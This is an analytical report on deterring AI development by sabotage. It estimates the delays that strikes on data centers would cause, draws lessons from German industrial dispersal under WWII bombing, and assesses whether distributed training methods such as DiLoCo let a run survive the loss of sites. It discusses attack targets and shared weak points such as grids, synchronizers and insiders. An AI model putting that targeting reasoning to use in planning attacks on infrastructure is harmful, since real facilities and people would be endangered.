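The assumption about software could be wrong in either direction. Losing compute will slow software progress more than the author expects if better methods come mainly from large experiments, and less if they come mainly from ideas that researchers can test with little compute. Better methods are also one reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI but not halt it permanently.

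The omissions suggest that the delay could be longer than in the model, particularly if the victim is less determined than the author assumes. They are much weaker evidence that the delay would be permanent.

### Why a Chinese strike would be harder

The author considers a disabling American strike on China very difficult, and a disabling Chinese strike on the United States almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more sites, and its armed forces are much less able to fight far from home.

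The difference in compute makes this worse. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, and China has 10%. If China somehow destroyed 90% of the American share, the United States would still have about 7% of the original total, not far below China's share. If the United States destroyed 90% of the Chinese share, China would have 1%. If each did this to the other, the United States would be ahead by the same ratio as before.

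China would also hurt itself by attacking the production of American chips, because it still depends heavily on legal and smuggled Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes too. It will depend on them less if Huawei and China's chip factories can supply more of the country's needs, but those factories would then be obvious targets for an American response. The author expects such an exchange to leave China further behind than it was at the start.

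These estimates suggest that mutual assured AI malfunction is not mutual, at least for kinetic attacks. The United States is the country most likely to reach superintelligence first, and it is also harder to stop by force than China. China would have to rely more on spies, cyberattacks and other covert means, which the model does not cover.

### If most of the chips were on one campus

The author estimates conservatively that an attacker would have to destroy several dozen sites, counting both data centers and chip factories. The attacker would have to hit some more than once, since a strike may disable only part of a campus, as at Yandex's Kaluga site. A megaproject would leave considerably fewer sites to destroy, but the added delay would depend on what the country kept elsewhere.

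If the project's campus held only a small share of the country's compute, as Colossus 2 does, destroying it would stop the leading training run but leave over 90% of that compute intact. The government could then take over other companies' chips and resume training from a backup of the weights. The delay would probably be months, most of them spent reorganizing.

A country that had put nearly everything on one campus would be much worse off, because its leading project would already have had all the chips it could get, leaving no reserve to take over. Considering chip supply alone, the illustrative country would have 150 units one year after losing all 100, and would be about seven months behind. But those 150 units need a building with power and cooling. If the country had planned to install them on the destroyed campus, the delay would depend on construction time rather than chip supply,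 and a large campus takes one to almost four years to build.

A government in a hurry could build faster. In 2024, xAI said it had set up its original Memphis cluster in an old factory in 122 days. But that cluster was a small fraction of the size of today's largest campuses, and rebuilding one of those would take longer. A delay of one to three years seems plausible for a country that had almost all its compute on one campus and was not building a second. That is close to the strike model's estimate for attacks on dozens of sites, although the attacker would need to disable only one.

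Concentrating compute at one site would also remove much of the United States' advantage over China in this respect. China may be unable to destroy dozens of American sites, but it might still be able to disable one. A single target would allow a limited attack, possibly by an insider instead of a missile. The author considers such an attack more plausible than a campaign against a whole industry.

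### What the delay would be worth

A delay of one to five years is far too short to create a lasting stalemate like the one between the nuclear powers. But it could let an attacking country that is six months behind catch up or take the lead, provided its own work continued undamaged.

The author doubts that either of the obvious uses of the delay would work well. An attacker afraid of foreign domination would have given its rival a strong reason to treat it as an enemy. It would then have a few years either to try to win the race, which it would probably still lose, or to impose inspections by force on a country with every incentive to evade them. An attacker that wanted more time for safety research might get much less than a year of careful work from a year of delay, because the victim might move its AI work into protected military sites and concentrate on capabilities that could defeat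 the next attack.

For these reasons the author would rather base deterrence on milder measures, such as cyberattacks or economic sanctions, if they can be made threatening enough. Nobody has yet produced a comparable estimate of how long these measures would delay a rival.

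## What dispersing industry under bombing achieved in the Second World War

How long an attack delays an AI project depends largely on how well its owners can recover. The best-documented industrial recovery under attack is Germany's between 1943 and 1945, when aircraft makers moved from big factories to mills, mines and forests while American and British bombing continued. The US Strategic Bombing Survey inspected the plants, collected production records and questioned the people who had run them. Its *Summary Report* (1945) condenses about 200 reports. Dispersal kept aircraft production going for most of 1944, at a high cost, but then failed because the railways broke down.

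### From 27 aircraft plants to about 300

Before the war, Germany prepared for bombing by building its new aircraft factories in open country, keeping most buildings below 75,000 square feet, and having several companies make the same model with matching tools. But when officials finished a plan for wider dispersal in 1942, the high command disliked its defensive character and manufacturers thought it inefficient. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944, the same month that escorted bombers hit 26 aircraft and engine plants in six days.

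Karl-Otto Saur, who ran the emergency staff for fighter production, planned to break up the 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones. About 300 of these existed when the war ended, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). Engine makers spread from about 51 plants to 249 between April and August 1944.

German aircraft output rose throughout the bombing and dispersal, from 15,556 in 1942 to 25,527 in 1943 and 39,807 in 1944. Caltech's Engineering and Science Monthly reported that German officials had expected to lose half of scheduled fighter output for about two and a half months after the February raids. Instead, production of single-engine fighters rose 30% in March and had tripled by September.

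Most of that increase had causes other than dispersal. The factories had been working a single shift and had at least twice the capacity they needed. The government had ordered the increase in August and October 1943, and unfinished parts had piled up because that autumn's raids mainly hit final assembly. Saur's staff then imposed a 72-hour week, tripled the meat ration for people who worked it, threatened managers with Dachau, and skimped on spare parts. Many of the new aircraft were small fighters, so output rose less by weight than by number.

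Dispersal made the German aircraft industry much harder to find. The Allies never located any of the factories that Messerschmitt hid in forests, and their official estimate of German output in 1944 was 22,440 aircraft, little more than half the true figure. They also had trouble judging what they had hit, because aerial photographs showed factory roofs but not the machines inside. Inspectors later rated over 60% of the wartime estimates of equipment damage in airframe plants as poor. An attacker would have similar trouble using satellite images to judge the damage to chips inside an AI campus.

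### What it cost

The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that bombing reduced Germany's aircraft production by about 18,000 between July 1943 and December 1944. Germany built 53,000 aircraft in that period, about a quarter fewer than it would have built without the bombing. Damage to factories caused about half of the loss, and dispersal and the inefficiency that followed caused the other half. The Survey also thought that Germany would probably have lost at least as much production if it had not dispersed, so dispersal may have brought no net gain in aircraft.

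Karl Frydag, who chaired the industry's main committee, estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers. Many of these extra workers moved materials, inspected parts or followed up late deliveries. Every small workshop needed its own material stocks, supervisors and tools. The shortage of toolmakers helps explain why aircraft output missed its targets in the second half of 1944. Quality also suffered somewhat. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, complained that landing-gear wheels didn't always match, but the Survey found no conclusive evidence that production faults had reduced performance by more than 5 to 10%.

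The engine maker BMW had the worst experience. It lost about 600 engines to two raids on its Munich plant in 1943. In the summer of 1944 it began moving production to a railway tunnel in Alsace. It finished in September, then had to move back because the Allied armies were approaching. BMW lost several thousand engines to the two moves and a raid in May.

### How much bombing cut output

The estimate of 18,000 aircraft comes from comparing actual production with official plans, so it is reliable only if the plans were realistic. Frydag believed the industry could have met them, but he had an obvious reason to blame the bombing rather than the industry's management. In *Why the Allies Won* (1995), the historian Richard Overy cites a German calculation from January 1945 that bombing had left aircraft production 31% below plan in 1944 and tank production 35% below.

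Historians also disagree about which raids mattered. The Survey concluded that British attacks on cities had little effect on war production before the autumn of 1944. Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that the 1943 attacks on the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, stopped armaments production from growing for months. Phillips O'Brien argued in 2015 that production figures understate the damage because so many German weapons never reached the battlefield.

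The last point is hard to settle because nobody fully knows what happened to the fighters. German commanders in France said they had only 80 operational aircraft on D-Day, and the US Strategic Bombing Survey had "no clear answer" about the rest. Some may have been lost on the ground or on the way to their bases, and others probably lacked fuel or pilots.

None of these historians would treat rising output as proof that bombing had failed, because output can rise after an attack and still be well below what it would have been. Similarly, if a country's stock of AI chips is growing fast, it could keep growing after an attack and still be well below what it would have been.

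### Ball bearings at Schweinfurt

Ball bearings were the German industry most like an AI megaproject, because plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of them. Almost every weapon with moving parts needed them. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, feared that losing five or six bearing factories could halt production at thousands of others.

About 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on August 17, 1943, and 36 did not return. The town's output in September was 35% of its earlier level. Another 228 bombers attacked on October 14. Of these, 62 were lost, more than a quarter, and 138 more came back damaged. The Americans stopped sending bombers that far without fighter escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

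Germany used those months well. A special commissioner seized all the stocks of bearings he could find, which were surprisingly large, and rationed them. Engineers discovered that salesmen had persuaded them to use bearings where they weren't needed. They removed up to 80% of the bearings in airframes, though hardly any in engines. Undamaged factories elsewhere made more bearings. Most of the machines at Schweinfurt had survived, so workers moved some of them to new sites under a dispersal plan that had been unused since the previous year.

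The Survey's two accounts differ on how quickly production recovered. The aircraft report says it was almost normal within three months, while the summary says it returned to its old level only by the autumn of 1944. The summary counts the later raids, which may explain the difference. Both found that the attacks never caused a critical shortage. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, American commanders had expected the attacks to achieve much more because they judged lost production by the visible damage.

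Dispersal came last in this recovery. Stocks and substitutes kept the aircraft factories supplied in the meantime, and the pause in the bombing gave dispersal time to work. If the Americans had been able to return every week, the result might have been different.

### Britain's shadow factories

Britain began earlier, in 1936, when the government started paying car companies to build and run extra aircraft and engine factories. These were called shadow factories because they operated alongside the companies' normal business, not because they were secret. The main aim was to make more aircraft, but the scheme also gave Britain alternative suppliers before the bombing started.

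Dispersing production was difficult even when it was planned in advance. The huge works at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, had delivered no Spitfires by May 1940, when the government transferred it from the car maker Lord Nuffield to the aircraft company Vickers. It eventually built about 12,000, more than half of all Spitfires. In September 1940, German bombers wrecked the original Spitfire works in Southampton. Its owners then improvised much as the Germans did later, spreading the work over garages, laundries and bus depots across southern England. But by then Castle Bromwich, a second large factory, was already producing Spitfires.

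The comparison makes Britain look somewhat better than it should, because Britain never faced bombing as heavy as Germany did in 1944. Germany's earlier preparations also helped more than its late rush to disperse suggests. In May 1944 a raid knocked out the only factory making tail assemblies for Focke-Wulf's own fighter plants. Two other companies built the same fighter under license, and Focke-Wulf could use their reserve tails until it had set up new workshops. In both countries, having a second complete producer before the attack was more useful than dividing up the first one afterwards.

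### Going underground

Germany's best-known underground factory was Mittelwerk, near Nordhausen, which made V-2 rockets. After British bombers hit the rocket research station at Peenemünde in August 1943, the government chose a set of tunnels that a company had begun digging in 1936 to store fuel. Workers started installing machines in September, and rocket production began in February 1944. Although the main tunnels already existed, the plant was not ready for full-time production until August, a year after the raid.

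Germany's move underground was also a crime, and any figure for what it cost Germany leaves out most of the harm. By the Survey's count, the rocket works used about 6,000 slave laborers and 3,100 Germans, and the SS held 20,000 people in the camp outside. Later historians estimate that about 60,000 prisoners passed through the Mittelbau-Dora camps and about 20,000 of them died. The Survey estimated that the rocket killed about 2,700 people in the London area.

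Messerschmitt gave the Survey a comparison of an underground plant with one of its forest factories.

| | Forest factory at Gauting | Underground plant at Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Planned working space | 60,000 sq ft | 45,000 sq ft |
| Completed working space | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 sq ft |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, and still unfinished |
| Cost | 700,000 marks | 4,076,000 marks |
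| Working time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | none |

Working space cost about 13 times as much per square foot in the underground plant as in the forest factory. The forest factory lost time to air-raid alarms, but it had all its planned working space after two months, while the underground plant had only 60% of its planned space after ten months.

Moving factories underground protected the machines from bombs, but not the power, water and transport they relied on. Daimler-Benz moved engine parts production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg, where damp air damaged the tools and drafts from the ventilation made many workers ill. In March 1945, bombers attacked a nearby railway bridge and damaged the mine's power cables, water plant and access road, but only a few rocks fell inside. The managers concluded that an underground factory was hopeless unless it had its own power, water,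 foundry and transport and did its own final assembly, which would have meant putting the whole project back in one place.

### How the weak point moved

The small plants had to send parts to one another, nearly all by rail or canal. To see why this was dangerous, suppose an assembly plant needs ten different parts, each from a separate workshop, and each delivery route has the same independent chance of being open on a given day.

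| Chance that each route is open | All ten parts arrive, with one source for each | All ten parts arrive, with two sources for each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |

Scattered suppliers barely affect the plant when the railways are good, but when the railways are poor it hardly works at all, and a second source helps much less. Real factories keep stocks, so a closed route stops production only when the stocks run out. Routes also tend to close at the same time, which makes a second source less useful than the table shows.

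Allied bombers began heavy attacks on German railways in September 1944. Weekly freight loadings fell from about 900,000 cars in August to 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 in early March. The attacks first disrupted goods that traveled in small lots and had to change trains in the big yards, including the components that dispersed factories sent one another. The US Strategic Bombing Survey called the attack on transport "the decisive blow" to the economy. Meanwhile, Germany was trying to reconcentrate its aircraft production underground and in two enormous concrete bunkers, which were about half built when the war ended.

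Dispersing the aircraft factories did not protect Germany's fuel supply. Thirteen synthetic oil plants made nearly all of the country's aviation gasoline, and three newer ones made the rest. The plants were too large and complex to disperse easily. Bombing cut output from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. As many as 350,000 men worked on repairs, dispersal and new underground plants. At Leuna, the largest plant, they often restarted production within days, but the bombers came back 22 times. Leuna averaged 9% of its capacity from the first attack to the end of the war, and Germany's largest synthetic rubber plant also stopped because it got its hydrogen from Leuna. In the same months, the aircraft factories produced a record number of fighters, but there was less and less fuel to fly them.

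The Allies never made electric power a main target, partly because they thought Germany could switch supplies from one region to another. The Survey concluded they were wrong. The German system had been short of power since the start of the war, and about 45 large stations provided almost 40% of its capacity.

Dispersal therefore protected the stage of production that Germany dispersed, but made the country more dependent on whatever connected and supplied the scattered sites. The US Strategic Bombing Survey thought, in hindsight, that the Allies should have looked for these dependencies sooner, in engine plants and specialized workshops. Speer agreed about the engine plants, but the head of the engine committee was less sure because he doubted that the available bombs could have wrecked the buildings.

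### How far this applies to AI

The comparison understates a data center's vulnerability in one respect. By September 1944 bombing had destroyed only about 5% of the machine tools in German engine plants, and crews often dug heavy equipment out of the rubble and put it back to work. But the motors and electrical controls on those machines fared much worse, especially in fires, and an AI server is electrical equipment throughout. Chips may well survive in an undamaged part of a building, but in the Gulf, water from firefighting added to the damage.

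An AI project also has less spare capacity than German wartime industry had. German factories could add a night shift, whereas a training cluster already runs day and night. Germany had enough standard machine tools throughout the war, while AI companies compete for every advanced chip they can get. The Germans had stockpiled ball bearings, but computing can't be stockpiled because a chip's idle hours can't be used later. The spare capacity in a country's AI industry is mostly chips doing other work, which a government could take over in an emergency.

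A lathe can run in a converted textile mill, but AI chips need far more power and cooling than such a building has. Trucks could carry surviving chips from a damaged campus, but there would be nowhere to plug them in unless another building was already prepared. The German approach of scattering production after the raids would therefore work badly for AI, and the British approach of setting up a second producer beforehand would work better. The British approach suits a country with several AI companies, while a country with one megaproject would have to pay for the duplicate itself.

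The links between sites are different too. A finished wing could wait a week in a railway siding and still fit the aircraft, but chips training one model must keep exchanging results. How much delay they can tolerate is a question about distributed training, and evidence from German railways doesn't help settle it. A network can, however, reroute data almost instantly, much faster than a coal train could be rerouted.

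The wartime lesson that applies best to AI is that dispersal shifts the weak point. Twenty AI campuses may still depend on the same regional grid, the same software and the same few chip factories. Germany's experience suggests that a determined attacker will eventually find such dependencies, though it took the Allies until the last year of the war.

Germany needed a steady supply of aircraft for as long as the war lasted, but an AI project racing to build one very capable model might only need to protect a training run for some weeks or months, and could copy the result afterwards. German aircraft production held up for about seven months after the order to disperse. If a dispersed AI project lasted as long, it might finish its run before an attacker worked out what connected the sites, provided that the sites were already working together when the run began.

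## Whether frontier training can be spread over many sites

Spreading a training run over many sites protects it only if the surviving sites can continue it. Google and OpenAI have trained large models across more than one site, and fast fiber can let a few large campuses work almost like a single site. A method called DiLoCo lets sites cooperate over much slower links, so a run that uses it depends less on any one site or cable. But the published tests of DiLoCo have used models far smaller than frontier models.

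### Why chips exchange updates

At each training step, the chips use a batch of examples to calculate how much to raise or lower each weight. Engineers call this long list of adjustments the gradient.

When several sites train one model, they usually use data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. Without the averaging, each site would train a separate model on a fraction of the data.

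These exchanges are very large. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of adjustments at two bytes each comes to 16 terabits. If the sites exchange a full set every ten seconds, each needs a link of at least 1.6 terabits per second. If a step takes ten seconds and they exchange only every hundredth step, the average falls to 16 gigabits per second. Real merging schemes need somewhat more. In a common one, the sites pass pieces of the data around a ring, and each of n sites sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the full set. With eight sites, that raises the average from 16 gigabits per second to 28.

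A project can therefore pay for very fast links or change the training method so that slow ones are enough. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls a run "distributed" if one party coordinates many sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" if many parties contribute their own chips. A megaproject spread over twenty campuses would be distributed, and unlike a group of volunteers, it could afford its own fiber.

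### Large campuses joined by fiber

As far as outsiders can tell, Google has been training models across multiple sites the longest. Its first Gemini model was trained across several data centers, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, though their number and the distances between them are unclear. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, describes three Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away. It expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

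SemiAnalysis's founder told Transformer that Microsoft plans to train models across distant regions and has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. It has also started adding support for links between data centers to the software its chips use to exchange data. Lockwood, in notes on multi-cluster training, takes this as a strong sign that the technique is becoming mainstream.

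Frontier developers train across campuses, but the best-documented cases involve a few sites fairly close together. Google's four campuses are about as far apart as the zones of an AWS region, and the attacks on Bahrain damaged several zones at once. Spreading a run over sites that close together protects it much less from a war than from a fire or a local power cut.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a far larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would use 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity at an existing power plant, and 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber would connect the sites in a ring. In 100 days, the cluster's roughly 3.7 million Nvidia chips could do 100 times as much computing as Grok 4's training took.

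To find out whether the links could keep up, Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion weights. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size extra examples add little. Epoch AI put that limit at about 1.1 billion tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. The run would then need about 1.8 million steps, so each could take no more than 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wanted the exchange of gradients to add at most 5% to this, or about a quarter of a second. The time for one exchange is

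signal delay + (number of weights × bits per weight) / link speed.

Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Sending 72 trillion 16-bit numbers at 6 petabits per second takes another 192 milliseconds, for a total of 216. The transfer time therefore depends much more on the link's capacity than on distance. A capacity of 6 petabits per second is about 30 times that of a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. In the worst case, the training run would take 105 days instead of 100.

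This is a calculation, and nobody has trained a model close to the size it assumes, which is 36 times that of the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power for them, partly because some future training method might need more communication than the links between sites allow. It expects companies to spread out mainly above 10 gigawatts. They would then choose sites for their spare power, and those may not be the easiest sites to protect.

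The 23 sites would also have to stay synchronized. In ordinary data parallelism, every site must finish a training step before any can begin the next, so one failure stops them all. Google has software that removes the failed chips and restarts the rest after a pause, and a project could presumably do the same with a whole site. However, it could not easily do without the fast fiber.

### DiLoCo step by step

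Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a way to train with far fewer exchanges. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication, and the method works in rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H ordinary steps, using its own share of the data and exchanging nothing with the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared starting point and sends the difference.
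4. An "outer optimizer" averages the differences and uses the average to update the shared weights.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated weights, and the next round begins.

If θ stands for the shared weights at the start of the round, and θᵢ for the weights that site i has after H steps, the update rule for k sites is

Δ = (1/k) × the sum of (θ − θᵢ) over all sites

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ).

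The simplest outer optimizer subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also keeps a running total, v, of earlier differences:

new v = 0.9v + Δ

new θ = θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9 × new v).

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and four sites move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. The differences are 0.10, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.08, so their average, Δ, is 0.09, and plain averaging would set the weight to 0.91. In the first round v is also 0.09, and the momentum rule sets the weight to about 0.88. The rule is designed to move the weight further than plain averaging would, on the assumption that a direction most sites took will still be right in the next round.

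In the main experiment, eight groups of chips trained a 150-million-parameter model and merged their results every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower perplexity means better text prediction. A conventional run with the same amount of compute and 500 times as much communication reached 15.30. Another conventional run used the same compute for eight times as many updates and reached 14.72, but it took eight times as long. The largest model in the paper had only 400 million parameters, and adding more than eight groups helped very little.

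The original method still sends everything at once, so a link that is idle for most of the round becomes a bottleneck at the end. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, continues training while the data is in transit, and shrinks each transmitted number to 4 bits. In simulations, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, even for a model with 100 billion weights, which would need 300 gigabits per second with conventional training.

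Larger models didn't need faster links in these simulations, because the computing in each step grows faster than the data to be sent. If the same were true of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, merging the sites' work once every hundred steps would cut the average traffic from each site to a few terabits per second, a small fraction of what one transatlantic cable can carry.

### What the slow links cost

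The copies drift apart between merges, and averaging them wastes some of what each has learned. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on models of different sizes, merging every 30 steps. The table gives the change in each model's final prediction error compared with conventional training on the same amount of data.

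| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as the model grows. Charles and colleagues used these results to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. DiLoCo beat conventional training at both sizes, as they had predicted for two copies of the model.

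Error falls so slowly as compute grows that offsetting a 1.1% increase takes much more compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. On that estimate, a 100-day run would take 50 days longer on the same chips, whereas Epoch AI's fiber ring might add five days. Extending the trend to 20 sites gives a factor of about 1.8.

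More recent results are better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found that training across eight groups of chips roughly matched conventional training on standard tests, for models of up to 9 billion weights. Their method did slightly worse than conventional training with a small amount of training data, and slightly better with 50 times as much. The second comparison is more relevant to frontier models, which train on a great deal of data. Training a frontier model this way could therefore take anywhere from no extra compute to 50% more, and only a much larger test would narrow that range.

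Google has also tried the method over real distances. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports that eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States trained a model with 12 billion weights over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. They worked about as fast as they would have in one data center, and more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. The last figure overstates the method's practical advantage, because anyone planning a conventional run over such distances would arrange for faster links. Douillard calls the system practical for production-level training but doesn't mention any Gemini model that used it.

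Small companies and volunteers have gone further in some ways by training over the ordinary internet. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the startup Prime Intellect, alternated between about 38 minutes of training and seven minutes of merging the results. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, had more than 70 contributors. According to Own Your Mind, Covenant's training method sends only the largest 1 to 3% of the changes to the model's parameters, at 2 bits each, and saves the rest for later rounds. 0G, a company that promotes decentralized AI, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 20 groups of chips with 1-gigabit connections. The company's headline figure, a 357-fold gain in speed over standard methods, does not measure the model's quality.

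Judging these projects by the number of weights in their models makes them look closer to the frontier than they are, because a large model may have had little training. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than models such as Grok 4. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, so they would need more than five years to catch up even if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at a much larger scale and that the main obstacle is finding enough chips, which a government with a dozen large campuses would already have.

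### What happens when a site is lost

A project with ten equal sites keeps 80% of its compute after losing two, and these methods should let it use that compute to continue the same run. Suppose the run was due to take 100 days, the attack comes on day 50, and nobody replaces the lost chips.

| Sites lost, out of ten | Delay to the run |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 days |
| 2 | about 13 days |
| 5 | 50 days |
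| 8 | 200 days |

A project on a single campus would have to find other chips or rebuild before it could continue. The ten-site project also loses the work the destroyed site had done since the last merge. If it merges every 100 steps and a step takes ten seconds, the loss is at most 17 minutes of one site's work.

The 2023 experiments offer some direct evidence for this arithmetic. In one, Douillard and colleagues halved the number of groups from eight to four midway through training. The model performed about as well as one that had started with four groups and finished with eight, so its quality depended on the total compute and hardly at all on when that compute was used. In another, they randomly discarded half of the updates, as a very unreliable network might, and perplexity rose by only 2.1%.

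Decoupled DiLoCo goes further by letting each group of chips train continuously, without waiting for the others. Each group sends its fragments to a central synchronizer, which can merge updates from as few as one group, though it normally waits a short time for more. The synchronizer gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more data. A group that returns after a long absence copies the current model weights from a healthy group, applies the updates it missed, and rejoins.

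Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful training. Conventional training reached 58% when it could drop failed chips and continue. The 27% given in Google's announcement is a weaker comparison because it is for conventional training that can't drop failed chips.

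Random chip failures are very different from a missile strike, which would permanently disable thousands of chips at once. But Google also tested the loss of entire groups, and training continued. All these tests used small models, but the method survives a loss because no group has to wait for another, and that doesn't obviously depend on model size.

New sites can also join a run. When Google temporarily doubled the number of groups training a 2-billion-parameter model, the run took 25% less time, while conventional training gained nothing from the same extra chips. Two generations of Google's chips also worked together. If a government took over other companies' chips in response to an attack, it could therefore make better use of different makes in different places than conventional training allows. But Google only mixed its own chips, and combining them with Nvidia's would probably be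 harder.

A project might not have to choose its training method in advance. In most of the 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues trained the model conventionally for 24,000 steps before switching to DiLoCo, and the model adapted after a brief setback. A project could perhaps train over fast fiber in peacetime, at little extra cost, and switch to DiLoCo if an attack cut the fiber. Nobody has reported trying this with a frontier model. Engineers would also need to have prepared the software and practiced with it, and the sites would have to be built already, as the German aircraft industry learned when it dispersed under bombing.

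### Work that splits more easily

Training on a fixed body of text is the hardest part of AI development to spread over many sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The sites that generate attempts don't have to exchange gradients, and they can use weights that are a few steps out of date, so slow links between sites do little harm.

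Prime Intellect used this for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Clark (2025) counted 18 contributors in America, Australia and Northern Europe soon after the run began, and Epoch AI puts the number of machines at more than 800. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. If a megaproject had the same ratio, about 80% of its compute for reinforcement learning could be almost anywhere, and losing one of those sites would mean losing only some unfinished attempts. The other 20% would still need a hub or a method like DiLoCo. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting, so even a company devoted to decentralized training sometimes finds one location more convenient.

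Running a finished model is the easiest work to spread over many sites, because thousands of copies can handle separate tasks without exchanging data. Losing one site out of ten removes a tenth of the capacity.

The intelligence recursion that advocates of mutual sabotage most want to deter may be harder to stop by bombing than the training run before it. A fleet of AI systems doing research would mostly need chips to run finished models and small experiments, so a country could probably spread the fleet over dozens of campuses with little loss of speed.

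### What the sites still share

Some methods of training across sites depend more on fiber than others. Epoch AI's ring needs nearly all its capacity at every step, whereas a DiLoCo run can use ordinary connections and tolerate long interruptions. But every method needs some link, because sites that never merge their results are training separate models.

Control software is a more serious shared weakness. Decoupled DiLoCo keeps failures in one group from spreading to the others, but all the groups rely on the synchronizer. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, which Google chose for their reliability, and the simulated failures affected the AI chips, not these processors. If the synchronizer failed completely, the project could presumably restart from a saved copy, but an intruder who secretly controlled the synchronizer could affect every site. So could an intruder who secretly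 controlled the program code that all the sites run. Merging also carries a sabotaged site's bad results into the shared weights, where the other sites' results dilute them but don't remove them.

Separate electricity supplies are easier to arrange, provided that the sites draw on different parts of the grid. Epoch AI's 23 sites would all be in the eastern United States, where regional grids are connected. A project could instead use many small sites, which are also harder to detect. Epoch AI considered spreading training over more than 1,000 sites and saw little benefit for a company, "except perhaps for concealing them".

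With data parallelism or DiLoCo, every site holds the full weights, so a thief has more sites to target. The draft SL5 standard's limits on outgoing data would also make this kind of training difficult. DiLoCo cuts traffic between sites a hundredfold or more, but each site must still regularly send out a file that is a sizable fraction of the model's size, even after compression to 4 bits per value.

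Another method, model parallelism, gives each site only some of the weights. According to Epoch AI, the startup Pluralis Research has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way over the internet. A thief would have to break into several sites to get the whole model. But if one site were destroyed, the run could not continue until another site loaded a copy of the missing weights. The project would have to keep spare copies of every part of the model and guard those too.

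## Whether AI data centers can be protected on government land or underground

Spreading a project over several campuses limits what a rival gains by destroying one, but each campus still needs protection, and a project with only one campus needs it most. A government can put a campus on guarded land, strengthen its buildings or bury it. These measures can make a campus much safer from intruders, terrorists and small drones, but there is little evidence that they could keep a gigawatt campus running through a missile attack by a major power.

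### Federal land

In January 2025 President Biden ordered the defense and energy departments to each find at least three federal sites where private companies could build very large AI data centers. He wanted them running at full capacity by the end of 2027. The order set security conditions and required developers to supply enough new clean power to match their use. In July President Trump replaced it with an order that removed the clean-energy rules and simplified reviews, according to RCR Wireless' *US DoE selects four federal sites for AI DC projects*.

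The same month, the Department of Energy named four sites (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*), and by late 2026 their progress varied widely. At Paducah, Kentucky, a former uranium enrichment plant, the investment company Brookfield and the power company NextEra plan a 1.8-gigawatt campus that will cost more than $100 billion of private money. The department expects construction to finish in 2031 (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). At Savannah River, South Carolina, the NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum in July to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center, though this was not a final award (NNSA, 2026).

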